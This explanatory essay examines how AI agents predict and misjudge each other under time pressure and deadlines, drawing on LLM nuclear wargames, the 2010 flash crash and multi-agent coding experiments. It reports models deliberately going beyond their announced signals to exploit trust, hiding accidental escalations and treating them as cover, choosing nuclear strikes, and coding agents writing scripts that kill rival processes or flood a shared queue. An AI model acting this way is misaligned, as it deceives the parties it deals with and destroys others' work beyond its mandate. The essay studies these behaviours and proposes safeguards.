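Seeing new observations while reasoning helped most when the agent had time to use them. On the Snake tasks used in training, it raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per step, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at 50. Gradually speeding up the clock during training then raised the score at 50 tokens to 0.85. If A could take in new observations while still reasoning about the request, it might notice that B had only cleared its own stuck job.

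Averaged across clock speeds, the trained model earned 33% more reward on familiar tasks and 55% more on unfamiliar ones than the best method that hadn't been trained against a clock. It also far outperformed a version of AgileThinker, but that version used a 4-billion-parameter model trained in games that paused while it reasoned. Wen and colleagues used much larger models in their version, so the result doesn't show that one trained model is generally better than a fast and slow pair.

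To learn when to stop thinking, A would have to recognize when more thought was unlikely to change its move. This could be hard to teach, because the method needs many practice games and control over their speed, and a developer has neither with a real rival. A could practise against simulated rivals, but it might then learn how long to think about them and not about B.

### Were the beliefs wrong or only late?

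These experiments scored how well agents played, but none tested whether an agent had correctly judged what another agent wanted. Pan and colleagues used single-player games, as did Schneider and colleagues. In Wen and colleagues' Overcooked test, the partner followed a script that chose at random where to deliver onions, so it had no hidden objective to infer. In the army and shooting games, every player knew that its opponents wanted to beat it. The agent that modelled human partners did infer their intentions, but the researchers measured its scores and ratings, not the accuracy of its inferences.

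We therefore can't tell why Kimi-K2-Thinking did so badly in real time. It may have understood its opponents well but reacted too late, or its understanding may also have worsened.

Some evidence suggests that less time to reason need not make beliefs less accurate. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on difficult puzzles about what people think other people believe. More reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. When the researchers cut reasoning off at different lengths, one Qwen model did best with a limit of 1,000 tokens and a larger one with 2,000. But nothing in these puzzles changes while the model thinks. And at the speed Wen and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's service, even 1,000 tokens would take about 47 seconds, almost twice as long as A can wait.

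The test with added delays gives good reason to think that a correct conclusion about another agent can lose its value if it arrives late, so a model that does well in a paused test of theory of mind may do badly when its partner keeps moving. But the evidence doesn't show that time pressure makes agents misjudge each other's objectives, or that faster models understand others less well. Objectives may even be easier to track under time pressure than positions and plans, because they usually change more slowly.

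A tester could separate late beliefs from wrong ones by running the cluster game in real time and making two copies of A whenever it moves. The first copy would report its belief about B immediately, and the second would report after reasoning about the same observations with no time limit. If both gave the same accurate answer but A's move failed because B had already acted, the belief was right but late. If the first copy's answer was less accurate than the second's, the time limit had harmed the inference. Some of the partners should change their behaviour during the game, because a belief about a partner goes out of date only if the partner changes.

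## Predicting a rival as a deadline approaches

An agent can also misjudge another by ignoring how little time the other has left. Deadline pressure comes from a known end to the interaction, which makes the remaining moves decisive no matter how long each one takes.

Suppose A and B know that they will share the cluster for exactly eleven rounds. A is a cooperator that holds back until B attacks and then attacks in every later round, while B is an exploiter. If B attacks in the tenth round, it scores 5 in that round and 2 in the last. If it waits until the last round to attack, it scores 4 and then 5. B therefore does best to hold back for ten rounds and attack in the eleventh, when its reputation no longer matters.

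A cooperator would also hold back for ten rounds, so A learns nothing about B's type from those rounds. If A's doubt started at 20%, it should still be 20%. Suppose A instead assumes that an exploiter would attack in each round with a probability of 20%. Ten peaceful rounds then lower A's doubt to less than 3%. If B requests administrator rights just before the last round, A's doubt rises to only 7%, so A holds back. If A had ignored the peaceful rounds, the same request would have raised its doubt to 43%, and it would have attacked.

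A deadline can also change the behaviour of an agent that never planned a late attack. Suppose the agent that controls more of the cluster at the deadline gets all of it and scores 4, while the other scores 0. B is behind and could try a reckless attack with a 10% chance of success, which is worth 0.4 points on average. While B still has a 30% chance of catching up by ordinary means, waiting is worth 1.2 points, so B waits. On the last move, B can no longer catch up that way, so the attack becomes its better option. B's objective hasn't changed, but A can no longer rely on B's earlier patience to predict what it will do.

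### Twenty-one simulated crises

In 2024, researchers put language models into wargames, both against each other and alongside human experts. A Stanford HAI brief from that May describes simulations in which models ran rival nations. All five models tested escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models.

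*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also recorded what each model expected its rival to do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One power had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

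Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model went through four steps:

1. Reflection: it assessed the situation, its own abilities, and how far it could trust its rival.
2. Forecast: it named the action it expected from its rival, with high, medium or low confidence.
3. Signal: it announced what it intended to do.
4. Action: it privately chose what it would really do.

The rival saw each signal only after the turn ended, so a signal could build or damage the sender's reputation but couldn't influence the move it described. Each model could see its rival's last five signals and actions, and major betrayals stayed in its memory for longer.

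The models chose from 30 described actions. Payne gave each one a number, which the models didn't see.

| Points | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion and a direct threat |
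| 450 to 725 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game immediately. Each action rated 125 points or higher had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more aggressive, and only the side that had the accident knew the increase was accidental.

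### Forecasts and signals

| Model | Average forecast error | Direction of error | Signals matched by actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | Expected 6 points too much aggression | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | Expected 43 points too little | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | Expected 55 points too much | 50% |

Payne writes that these errors come from games without a deadline, but according to his results table, they cover the whole tournament. The table is probably right, since it lists about 650 forecasts, and two players each making one forecast per turn would produce 658 over 329 turns. The averages therefore can't show whether the models' forecasts got worse as a deadline approached. The evidence for that comes from individual games.

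The accuracy of these forecasts is also hard to judge. An error of 85 points is most of the distance from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, but less than the step from 850 to 950. Payne doesn't compare the models with a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last action. The models also faced different rivals. About 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts came from a 40-turn game against a copy of itself in which neither side went above 125 points, so those moves were probably easy to predict.

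Some of the models' insights into each other may have come from their instructions. Payne quotes GPT-5.2's view that Gemini was prone to "erratic, dramatic gestures" and had a dangerously high tolerance for risk, and says that such assessments emerged by themselves. But the briefing for one side described the opposing leader in almost the same words.

Across all three models, actions matched signals about 70% of the time. Claude matched its signal 84% of the time when its action was below 200 points, but it went further than announced 70% of the time between 200 and 500 points and 60% of the time above 500. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) describes this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it later. He quotes Claude explaining that its rival probably expected more restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake.

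That quote shows that Claude sometimes knowingly exploited its reputation, but the percentages exaggerate the pattern. Payne counts an action as matching if it is within 50 points of the signal. Most conventional actions are that close to each other, so a model could announce one, choose another and still count as reliable. From 175 to 950 points, neighbouring actions are at least 75 points apart, so any change counts as a mismatch. Sorting turns by the action taken also makes high actions look like broken promises, because every sudden jump ends up in the high group, and accidents add to it.

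The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", but the rival reduced its aggression on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, and their success rates were nearly the same. Payne doesn't say how often rivals backed down when nobody had threatened them, so the threats might have had no effect.

### When time runs out

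Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, which the models knew from the start. In six of these, one side won outright more than two turns before the deadline.

| | No special deadline | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2's wins | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4's wins | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
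| Gemini 3 Flash's wins | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| GPT-5.2's average action | 78 points | 200 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4's average action | 187 points | 198 points |

GPT-5.2's explanations fit the example of the losing agent. On the last turn of a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that it was behind, with "no future turn to recover". It acknowledged that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous, but the alternative was certain defeat. It launched a limited nuclear strike (450 points) and won. Its rival, Claude, had forecast another conventional attack after seeing GPT-5.2 do exactly what it had announced for five turns.

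In another game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on its earlier nuclear warnings, which suggested that something was holding it back, but that "desperation may override those constraints". Claude still forecast only a test explosion, at 250 points. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, at 850 points, and won outright. GPT-5.2 had shown its earlier restraint when it still had time to recover, so that restraint was a much weaker guide to what it would do on turn 11.

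Payne concludes that recognizing a risk doesn't guarantee acting on it, much as other models have predicted an opponent's move correctly and then failed to use the prediction. But Claude may not have contradicted itself. It had to predict a single action, and a test explosion could have been the most likely one even if Claude thought something worse had a 40% chance. Similarly, in the cluster game, if A is 60% sure that B will show restraint, A would forecast restraint but should still attack. It would be better to ask the agent for the probability of every option and then check whether its own move allowed for the worst one.

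GPT-5.2's late attacks might look like the exploiter's plan from the eleven-round example. In a 20-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but launched a conventional attack. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced and forecast all-out conventional war (100 points) for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes (725 points), and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war.

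Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it meant to. Its signal for turn 19 matched the 725-point action it chose, but Gemini couldn't see the signal in time. Its stated reasons for the strikes were that it was losing territory and had almost no time left. If those reasons are accurate, the strikes were a desperate gamble rather than a planned betrayal.

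Claude made a similar last-turn gamble in a game that Payne counts as open-ended, although such games also had a known end. On turn 40, the last turn allowed, it called its position against GPT-5.2 "catastrophic", announced an action worth 175 points and took one worth 850. It won that game and all its other open-ended games.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents happened on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. The simulation told the affected model that its move had been unintended and invited it to consider telling its rival, but no model ever told its rival. The game rewards intimidation, so admitting an accident would have given up an advantage, and the rival could not have verified the admission.

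Some models tried to take advantage of their accidents. Claude wrote that an accidental escalation could provide cover for deliberate nuclear deployments, since its rival would see both as one strategy. Gemini wrote that an accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and decided to use this impression to secure its gains.

The opposing models blamed their rivals' character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude consistently tended to escalate and that its signals were unreliable. Payne calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining others' actions by their character while overlooking their circumstances. He warns that it can start a spiral neither side wants.

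GPT-5.2 should have considered an accident, but its conclusion about Claude was reasonable. Suppose a rival deliberately exceeds its signals in 60% of its nuclear-level moves, and accidents affect 10% of those moves. Then only about 6% of the moves that exceed its signals are purely accidental. If the rival deliberately exceeds its signals in just 5% of those moves, the purely accidental share rises to about two-thirds. Claude was closer to the first rival, at least by Payne's count. GPT-5.2 exceeded its signals in only 10% of all its moves, so its rivals had much more reason to suspect an accident.

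### Was it the deadline?

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. The scenarios without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power between nations. The scenarios with deadlines included a warning that the side that struck first would probably survive, and a threat to the regime's existence with the advice that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 might have responded to those words even without a deadline.

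Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds, before he enforced the deadline. That is the closest he comes to changing only the deadline, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

The win rates are also limited evidence that deadlines matter. If deadlines made no difference, a change as large as GPT-5.2's would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The same is true of Claude's change, but the two results aren't independent, because most of Claude's decline came from GPT-5.2's improvement. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with deadlines. Against Gemini, it won all three open-ended games and two of the three with deadlines.

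GPT-5.2's choice of weapons is stronger evidence that its behaviour changed. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended appearances, counting both sides of the game against its copy, and in all eight of its deadline games. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.3% of the time. We still can't tell whether the deadline or the scenario caused the change.

The rules also pushed the models towards escalation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents involving GPT-5.2, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini in both accidents, so luck may have contributed to two of GPT-5.2's six deadline wins.

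The scoring gave the models little reason to back down, because the less aggressive side usually lost territory. None of them chose any of the eight concessions. A forecaster that learned from these games would predict that a losing rival never concedes, and could be badly wrong about a rival that stood to gain from a compromise.

### Later games and critics

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how people would fight a war. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict human leaders, but it doesn't weaken those results as evidence about how AI agents treat each other. Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because their training data contains far more strategic writing about threats than about compromise.

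League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer another explanation. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed nations with a border dispute, in which AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

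This suggests that a rival's instructions may predict its behaviour better than the model it runs on. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the free choice of goals or of moves made their first two games more peaceful than Payne's. They also didn't vary the deadline, so their games don't test whether its effect replicates. They propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with a single model, changing the goals and the type of moves separately.

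Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, held the deadline fixed and varied which side was winning. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed nation in the last of ten rounds, the first nine of which were scripted. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The table shows how often five of the models launched a nuclear attack when the prompt was in English. Each result is based on 30 runs.

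| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 behaved almost exactly as the example of the losing agent predicts, launching only when it was about to lose. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it was winning comfortably. It never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games, so its restraint there seems to have depended on the situation. But launching in Touchent's game guaranteed victory without risk, so it wasn't a gamble. Every decision also came in the last round, so the results can't show what the models would have done with more time.

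The language of the prompt mattered too. When Opus 4.6 was losing, it launched in 90% of the English runs but 43% of the Japanese ones. An agent that knew its rival's model and had tested it in English could still make a poor forecast if the rival was prompted in Japanese.

Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, and nobody seems to have repeated his comparison on the newer ones. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) says that, given the deadline results, testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough. That advice holds even if the scenario's wording caused part of the change, because a real rival's instructions will also vary.

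### Deadlines in turns and in seconds

Payne set deadlines in turns, with no time limit on each turn. An agent that responds to being told it is on its last turn may not detect that it has only thirty seconds left.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer. With a limit of five to nine turns, the pairs agreed 98% to 100% of the time. With a limit of four to six minutes, stated only at the start, they agreed 4% of the time. Reminding them on every turn how many seconds were left raised this to 32%. The timed negotiations lasted about seven messages, as many as most of the turn limits allowed, and the offers were about as good with the reminders as without them, so the agents were failing to accept reasonable offers before time ran out.

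A therefore needs to know both when the deadline is and whether B has noticed it. If B has lost track of the time, A should expect B to carry on as before.

According to earlier research that Sehgal and colleagues cite, human negotiators tend to concede more as a deadline approaches. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 became more aggressive. What happens when time runs out may explain the difference. In a negotiation, both sides usually lose if they fail to agree, so both have a reason to concede. In Payne's games, the side that was ahead won, so only the side that was behind had a reason to do something drastic. To predict B's last move, A should work out what B will get if neither acts.

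### Hiding the last move

Whoever runs the cluster could make the end unpredictable. Suppose there is always some chance of another round, and A again holds back until B attacks and then attacks for good. An exploiter that attacks gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), so attacking doesn't pay as long as

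2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1

which is true when *d* is at least 1/3. An exploiter would then hold back for as long as it expected A to do the same.

An unpredictable end would also discourage the losing agent in the contest for the whole cluster from attacking recklessly. Patience is worth 1.2 points if there is another round and nothing if there isn't, so it beats the reckless attack, worth 0.4, whenever the chance of another round is above 1/3. But an agent too far behind to catch up would still lose nothing by attacking, so the cluster's operator would have to give the loser a share worth keeping, which it would forfeit if it attacked.

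## What changes at machine speed

Two agents that each make one mistake in every 1,000 moves will have their first mistake after about 500 rounds. That takes well over a year at one round a day, but half a second at 1,000 rounds a second. Interaction happens at machine speed when many moves pass before a person could notice a problem and intervene.

When agents act faster, they play more rounds of a dispute before anyone can clear it up, though speed doesn't change how many rounds the dispute would last if left alone. Suppose two tit-for-tat players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma each score 3 points per round as long as both cooperate, and a person needs ten minutes to notice an accidental defection and explain it to both players.

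| | One round a day | 1,000 rounds a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to the first error | 500 days | Half a second |
| Further rounds before the person steps in | 0 | 600,000 |
| Further errors in those rounds | 0 | About 1,200 |
| Points the pair loses | 1 | About 900,000 |

The slow pair loses only 1 point, in the round with the accident. The fast pair gradually falls into the usual mixture of retaliation and cooperation, and each player averages 2.25 points instead of 3.

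Cutting the error rate to a tenth would hardly help the fast pair, because they would still reach that average within the first minute. To match the slow pair's 500 days between errors, each fast player could make only one mistake in about 86 billion moves. A better recovery rule would help much more. If both players used contrite tit-for-tat, the pair would lose 2 points per accident, or about 2,400 in total.

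Language models usually take too long to answer to play 1,000 rounds a second, but they can write simple programs that can. In the conflict between three coding agents described earlier, Anthropic found that some agents wrote scripts to find and kill competing processes in a loop. Such a script acts on whatever the agent believed when writing it. Even if the agent later learns that its rivals were only following different instructions, the script will keep killing their processes until somebody turns it off.

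### Programs that react to each other

Automatic responses can also escalate each other. Suppose programs A and B each reserve part of a large cluster, and each always requests 10% more than the other last did, as a safety margin. Neither program is designed to take over the cluster, but after 48 steps the requests are almost a hundred times as large. At one step a day, the requests would take about a week to double, and somebody would probably ask why. At 1,000 steps a second, all 48 steps take about a twentieth of a second.

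Something similar happened in the US stock market during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate US futures and share trading, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large US companies.

1. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
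2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes.
3. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. With few other buyers around, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
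5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and soon began to recover.

The fund's program in effect treated high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts among themselves, it would aim to sell 1,800, even though there were no new buyers. The CFTC and SEC staff warn that high volume does not reliably show that a market can absorb sales.

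The other programs couldn't see what the fund was doing. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, explain that the exchange published the prices and sizes of completed trades and of waiting orders near the current price, but not the traders' identities. A program could infer that there was heavy selling, but not whether one fund was protecting an existing investment or many sellers had learned of a disaster. The first would be a chance to buy cheaply and the second a reason to get out, but heavy selling was likely in both cases, so it did little to show which was happening. People had the same difficulty, and several trading firms told investigators that they had feared a "cataclysmic event" that they didn't yet know about.

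Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it. The 16 accounts they put in this group together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, and their holdings followed much the same pattern as on the three previous days. An observer could have predicted that these traders would buy a little and soon sell it again. To foresee the crash, the observer would also have needed to know about the fund's program and how much the fund still had to sell.

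The crash is good evidence that automatic responses can amplify each other. But the programs involved followed much simpler rules than a language model does, and the market was already under strain, so we can't infer from it how often agents that reason about each other would let this happen.

### Making the same mistake together

Agents built on the same model can overwhelm a shared system without reacting to each other, because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

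One program working at that rate would need about 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, but ten would need just over two hours. The figures show that the agents wasted an enormous number of requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had asked less often, so we can't tell how much useful work the excess requests prevented.

Agents can flood a shared queue even when they understand each other correctly. Suppose ten agents share a queue that accepts requests at random. If nine of them ask once a second and the tenth asks 30 times a second, the tenth gets 77% of the accepted jobs. If all ten ask 30 times a second, each gets 10%, the same share as if all had asked once a second. An agent that correctly predicts that the others will flood the queue has good reason to do the same, so predicting each other more accurately would not solve the problem.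 The agents need an agreement or a limit that someone can enforce.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the underlying model collaborates. In another of its experiments, a group of agents had to make something impressive, and more than half built either ray tracers, which simulate light to draw images, or compilers that can compile themselves. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different developers.

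### Signals that people or machines miss

Even a well-chosen signal may not work if people designed it for other people and a machine has to interpret it. RAND, a US research organization, examined this problem in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played the governments of China, the United States and US allies in a future where all of them had military AI and autonomous weapons. According to RAND, the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. The players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems.

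In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's move-by-move account of the wargame, Japan and the United States held a naval exercise with their missile defences set to full autonomy, and China watched. China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the US side. China later sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, says that the first human deaths made it "a different game". China fired missiles at the Japanese and US fleets, and the game ended with the United States saying it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

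In this account, the players escalated mainly because they misread each other. China may have thought destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft was a fairly safe way to apply pressure, while Japan and the United States found it unacceptable. None of these moves obviously depended on a machine reacting faster than a person could. The account is a summary, so it may leave out the exchanges RAND had in mind when it blamed speed.

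RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. Suppose a commander pulls some ships back to calm a crisis. A program that tracks only the positions of weapons might classify this as preparation for a longer-range attack and respond before anyone receives the commander's explanation.

The wargame shows that such misunderstandings are plausible, but not that they are likely. RAND calls its report exploratory, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that wargame results depend on who takes part. People also had to imagine the machines' behaviour, so the game is better evidence of what those people expected from military AI than of what such systems would do.

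### When speed helps

Fast agents can also collect evidence sooner. The observer in the earlier example needed nearly 19,000 observations to tell two similar agents apart. Collecting them would take 52 years at one a day, but 19 seconds at 1,000 a second.

The agents can use the same speed to check each other's explanations. Suppose B's program stops A's job, and A now puts the probability that B is an exploiter at 1/3. B sends a log showing that its user had ordered the memory cleared before A's job began. If a cooperator could produce such a log 90% of the time and an exploiter could forge one 30% of the time, A's estimate falls to 1/7. The exchange could take a few milliseconds, so fast agents might settle the question before either makes another harmful move.

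However, more observations don't always mean more evidence. Agent A learns no more from repeated effects of one bug, or from months of peaceful sharing, when they are compressed into a few seconds. Speed helps most when the agents meet varied situations and can check claims against something that is hard to fake.

### The argument over flash wars

A flash war would be one that automated systems start or escalate before leaders can stop them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out the arguments on both sides. Leaders who fear losing a fast war before they can make a decision might prepare to launch nuclear weapons on the first warning, or authorize others in advance to launch them. People also rely more on intuition when rushed. On the other hand, armed forces want weapons that work, test them carefully, and have strong reasons to keep control over escalation.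 US policy in 2022 required human involvement in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

According to the article, there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the question, but countries will probably take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is more optimistic. It objects that warnings about flash wars rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that many of those warnings overlook how better information can reduce tension. In 2023 CSIS ran its own exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, who led a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one how capable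 the rival's AI was. The players didn't know that the rival was following a script and would escalate in every round.

The two groups didn't differ significantly in how forcefully they first responded or in how they judged the risk of nuclear escalation. In the first round, about 60% of the choices made by players who didn't know the rival's AI capabilities were mid-level actions that could test the rival, compared with 36% in the other group. In the last round, after large conventional attacks, the players who didn't know the rival's capabilities chose significantly harsher conventional responses.

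With about 14 players in each group, a study like this can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation. Its failure to find a difference in perceived nuclear risk is therefore weak evidence that none exists. CSIS acknowledges that the study needs more players and more conditions, including one in which the rival has no AI. More importantly, people chose every move for the players' side and the rival couldn't react to those moves, so the exercises couldn't produce the feedback between two AI systems that critics fear. They tested only how experts respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI.

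CSIS also argues that an algorithm trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of examples. Developers would have to train an early-warning algorithm on simulated nuclear attacks because there have been so few real ones, and training on simulations makes errors more likely.

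A calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If half of its training examples were attacks, it may treat an alarm as 99% likely to be real. If only one in a million observations in use is an attack, the true probability is about one in 10,000. The detector's estimate depends on whether the developers correct for the difference in attack rates.

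The flash crash is a real example of the harmful feedback the warnings describe, but financial programs aren't armies, and nobody can yet say how likely a flash war is. CSIS's clearest finding was that people acted more harshly when they didn't know how their rival's machines worked, which also supports part of the warnings.

### Measures that leave time for inference

The best-known measure is a trading halt. During the five-second pause in the flash crash, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but couldn't complete trades, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). Programs could therefore react to new information without pushing the price down further. A cluster's operator could similarly let agents exchange messages while blocking commands that stop other agents' jobs.

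There is some evidence that the pause worked. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began, while the share market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. CME Group has an interest in praising its own system, and low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. But Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an advisory committee thought this one had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short in future. Five seconds was too short for people to investigate, so the pause probably helped by giving new buy orders time to arrive.

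Pausing only some of the participants can make matters worse. At about 2:45 p.m., many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because prices had moved too far. Some firms then withdrew from the market, leaving hardly any buyers for some shares, and a few trades went through at a penny a share. In the cluster, an agent that pauses alone is exposed to any exploiter that carries on. A halt therefore needs someone with the power to stop everyone. A cluster's operator has that power, but no authority has it over rival countries. Halts also delay legitimate work, and agents that see one coming may rush to act before it starts.

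FOW describes a milder version that US regulators were considering, called "limit up/limit down". After a large price move, trading could continue only within a set price range until buyers or sellers returned. The equivalent for the cluster would be to let agents keep working but cap how much they could take from each other.

A batch auction removes much of the advantage of being fast, because the system collects requests for a fixed period and then handles them together. If the job queue did this once a minute and counted each agent's repeated requests as one, an agent would gain nothing by asking 30 times a second. But every agent could wait up to a minute, including one with an urgent job. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend reopening markets with an auction after a pause, so that traders have to respond together instead of racing each other. They base this on an economic model and didn't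 test it. Anthropic didn't try auctions in its experiment.

Rate limits directly reduce the number of requests. Limiting each program in the job-queue experiment to one request a second would have cut the total from 2.4 million to about 80,000, though it wouldn't have created room for more jobs. Rate limits can also give people time to respond. In the opening example, if the players were slowed to one round every 1.2 seconds, the next error would be about ten minutes away on average. But that is 1,200 times slower, which would defeat the purpose of many fast systems. An agent could also get around a limit by creating copies of itself, so the operator must be able to tell which requests come from the same user. Kirilenko and colleagues prefer changes in market design to limits or fees on fast traders, because they expect those traders to pass the costs on to everyone else.

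Declared identities and instructions would address the problem the trading programs couldn't solve. If the fund had announced that it was selling 75,000 contracts to protect an existing investment, buyers would have had less reason to fear hidden bad news. But other traders could have used the announcement to sell before the fund did, which would have lowered the price the fund received. Declarations can also be false unless others have some way to verify them.

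Some evidence suggests that declarations help. Coding agents did much better when they received each other's exact requests, although they also had other help. CSIS's players were less aggressive when they knew their rival's AI capabilities. Neither result comes from agents acting at machine speed.

Declaring rules of behaviour may help even if only one side does it. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a wargame about a crisis in the South China Sea in which both sides had many uncrewed ships and aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the expert players wanted the United States and its allies to publish safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused to follow them. Tom Shugart, who organized the game, argues that the United States would give up little, since it would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules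 anyway. Predictable behaviour on one side would also remove one source of accidents. These are expert judgements from a game, and no one has measured the effect.

Delaying irreversible acts makes mistakes less harmful. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. The cluster's operator could require any agent that stops another agent's job to suspend the job and keep its data for an hour before deleting anything.

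This would also change how the agents treat each other. Suppose a cooperator that holds back under attack scores 1 instead of 0 because it can recover its work. Holding back then has an expected score of 3*p* + 1, where *p* is the probability that the other agent holds back, and attacking still has an expected score of *p* + 2. The cooperator can therefore hold back if *p* is at least 1/2, instead of 2/3. After B's request for administrator rights, A would no longer have to attack because of its doubt of 0.43. Countries that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack may be calmer for a similar reason, since waiting is less dangerous for them, although a missile strike can't be suspended halfway through. Keeping suspended jobs also takes up storage and delays agents that have a good reason to delete them.

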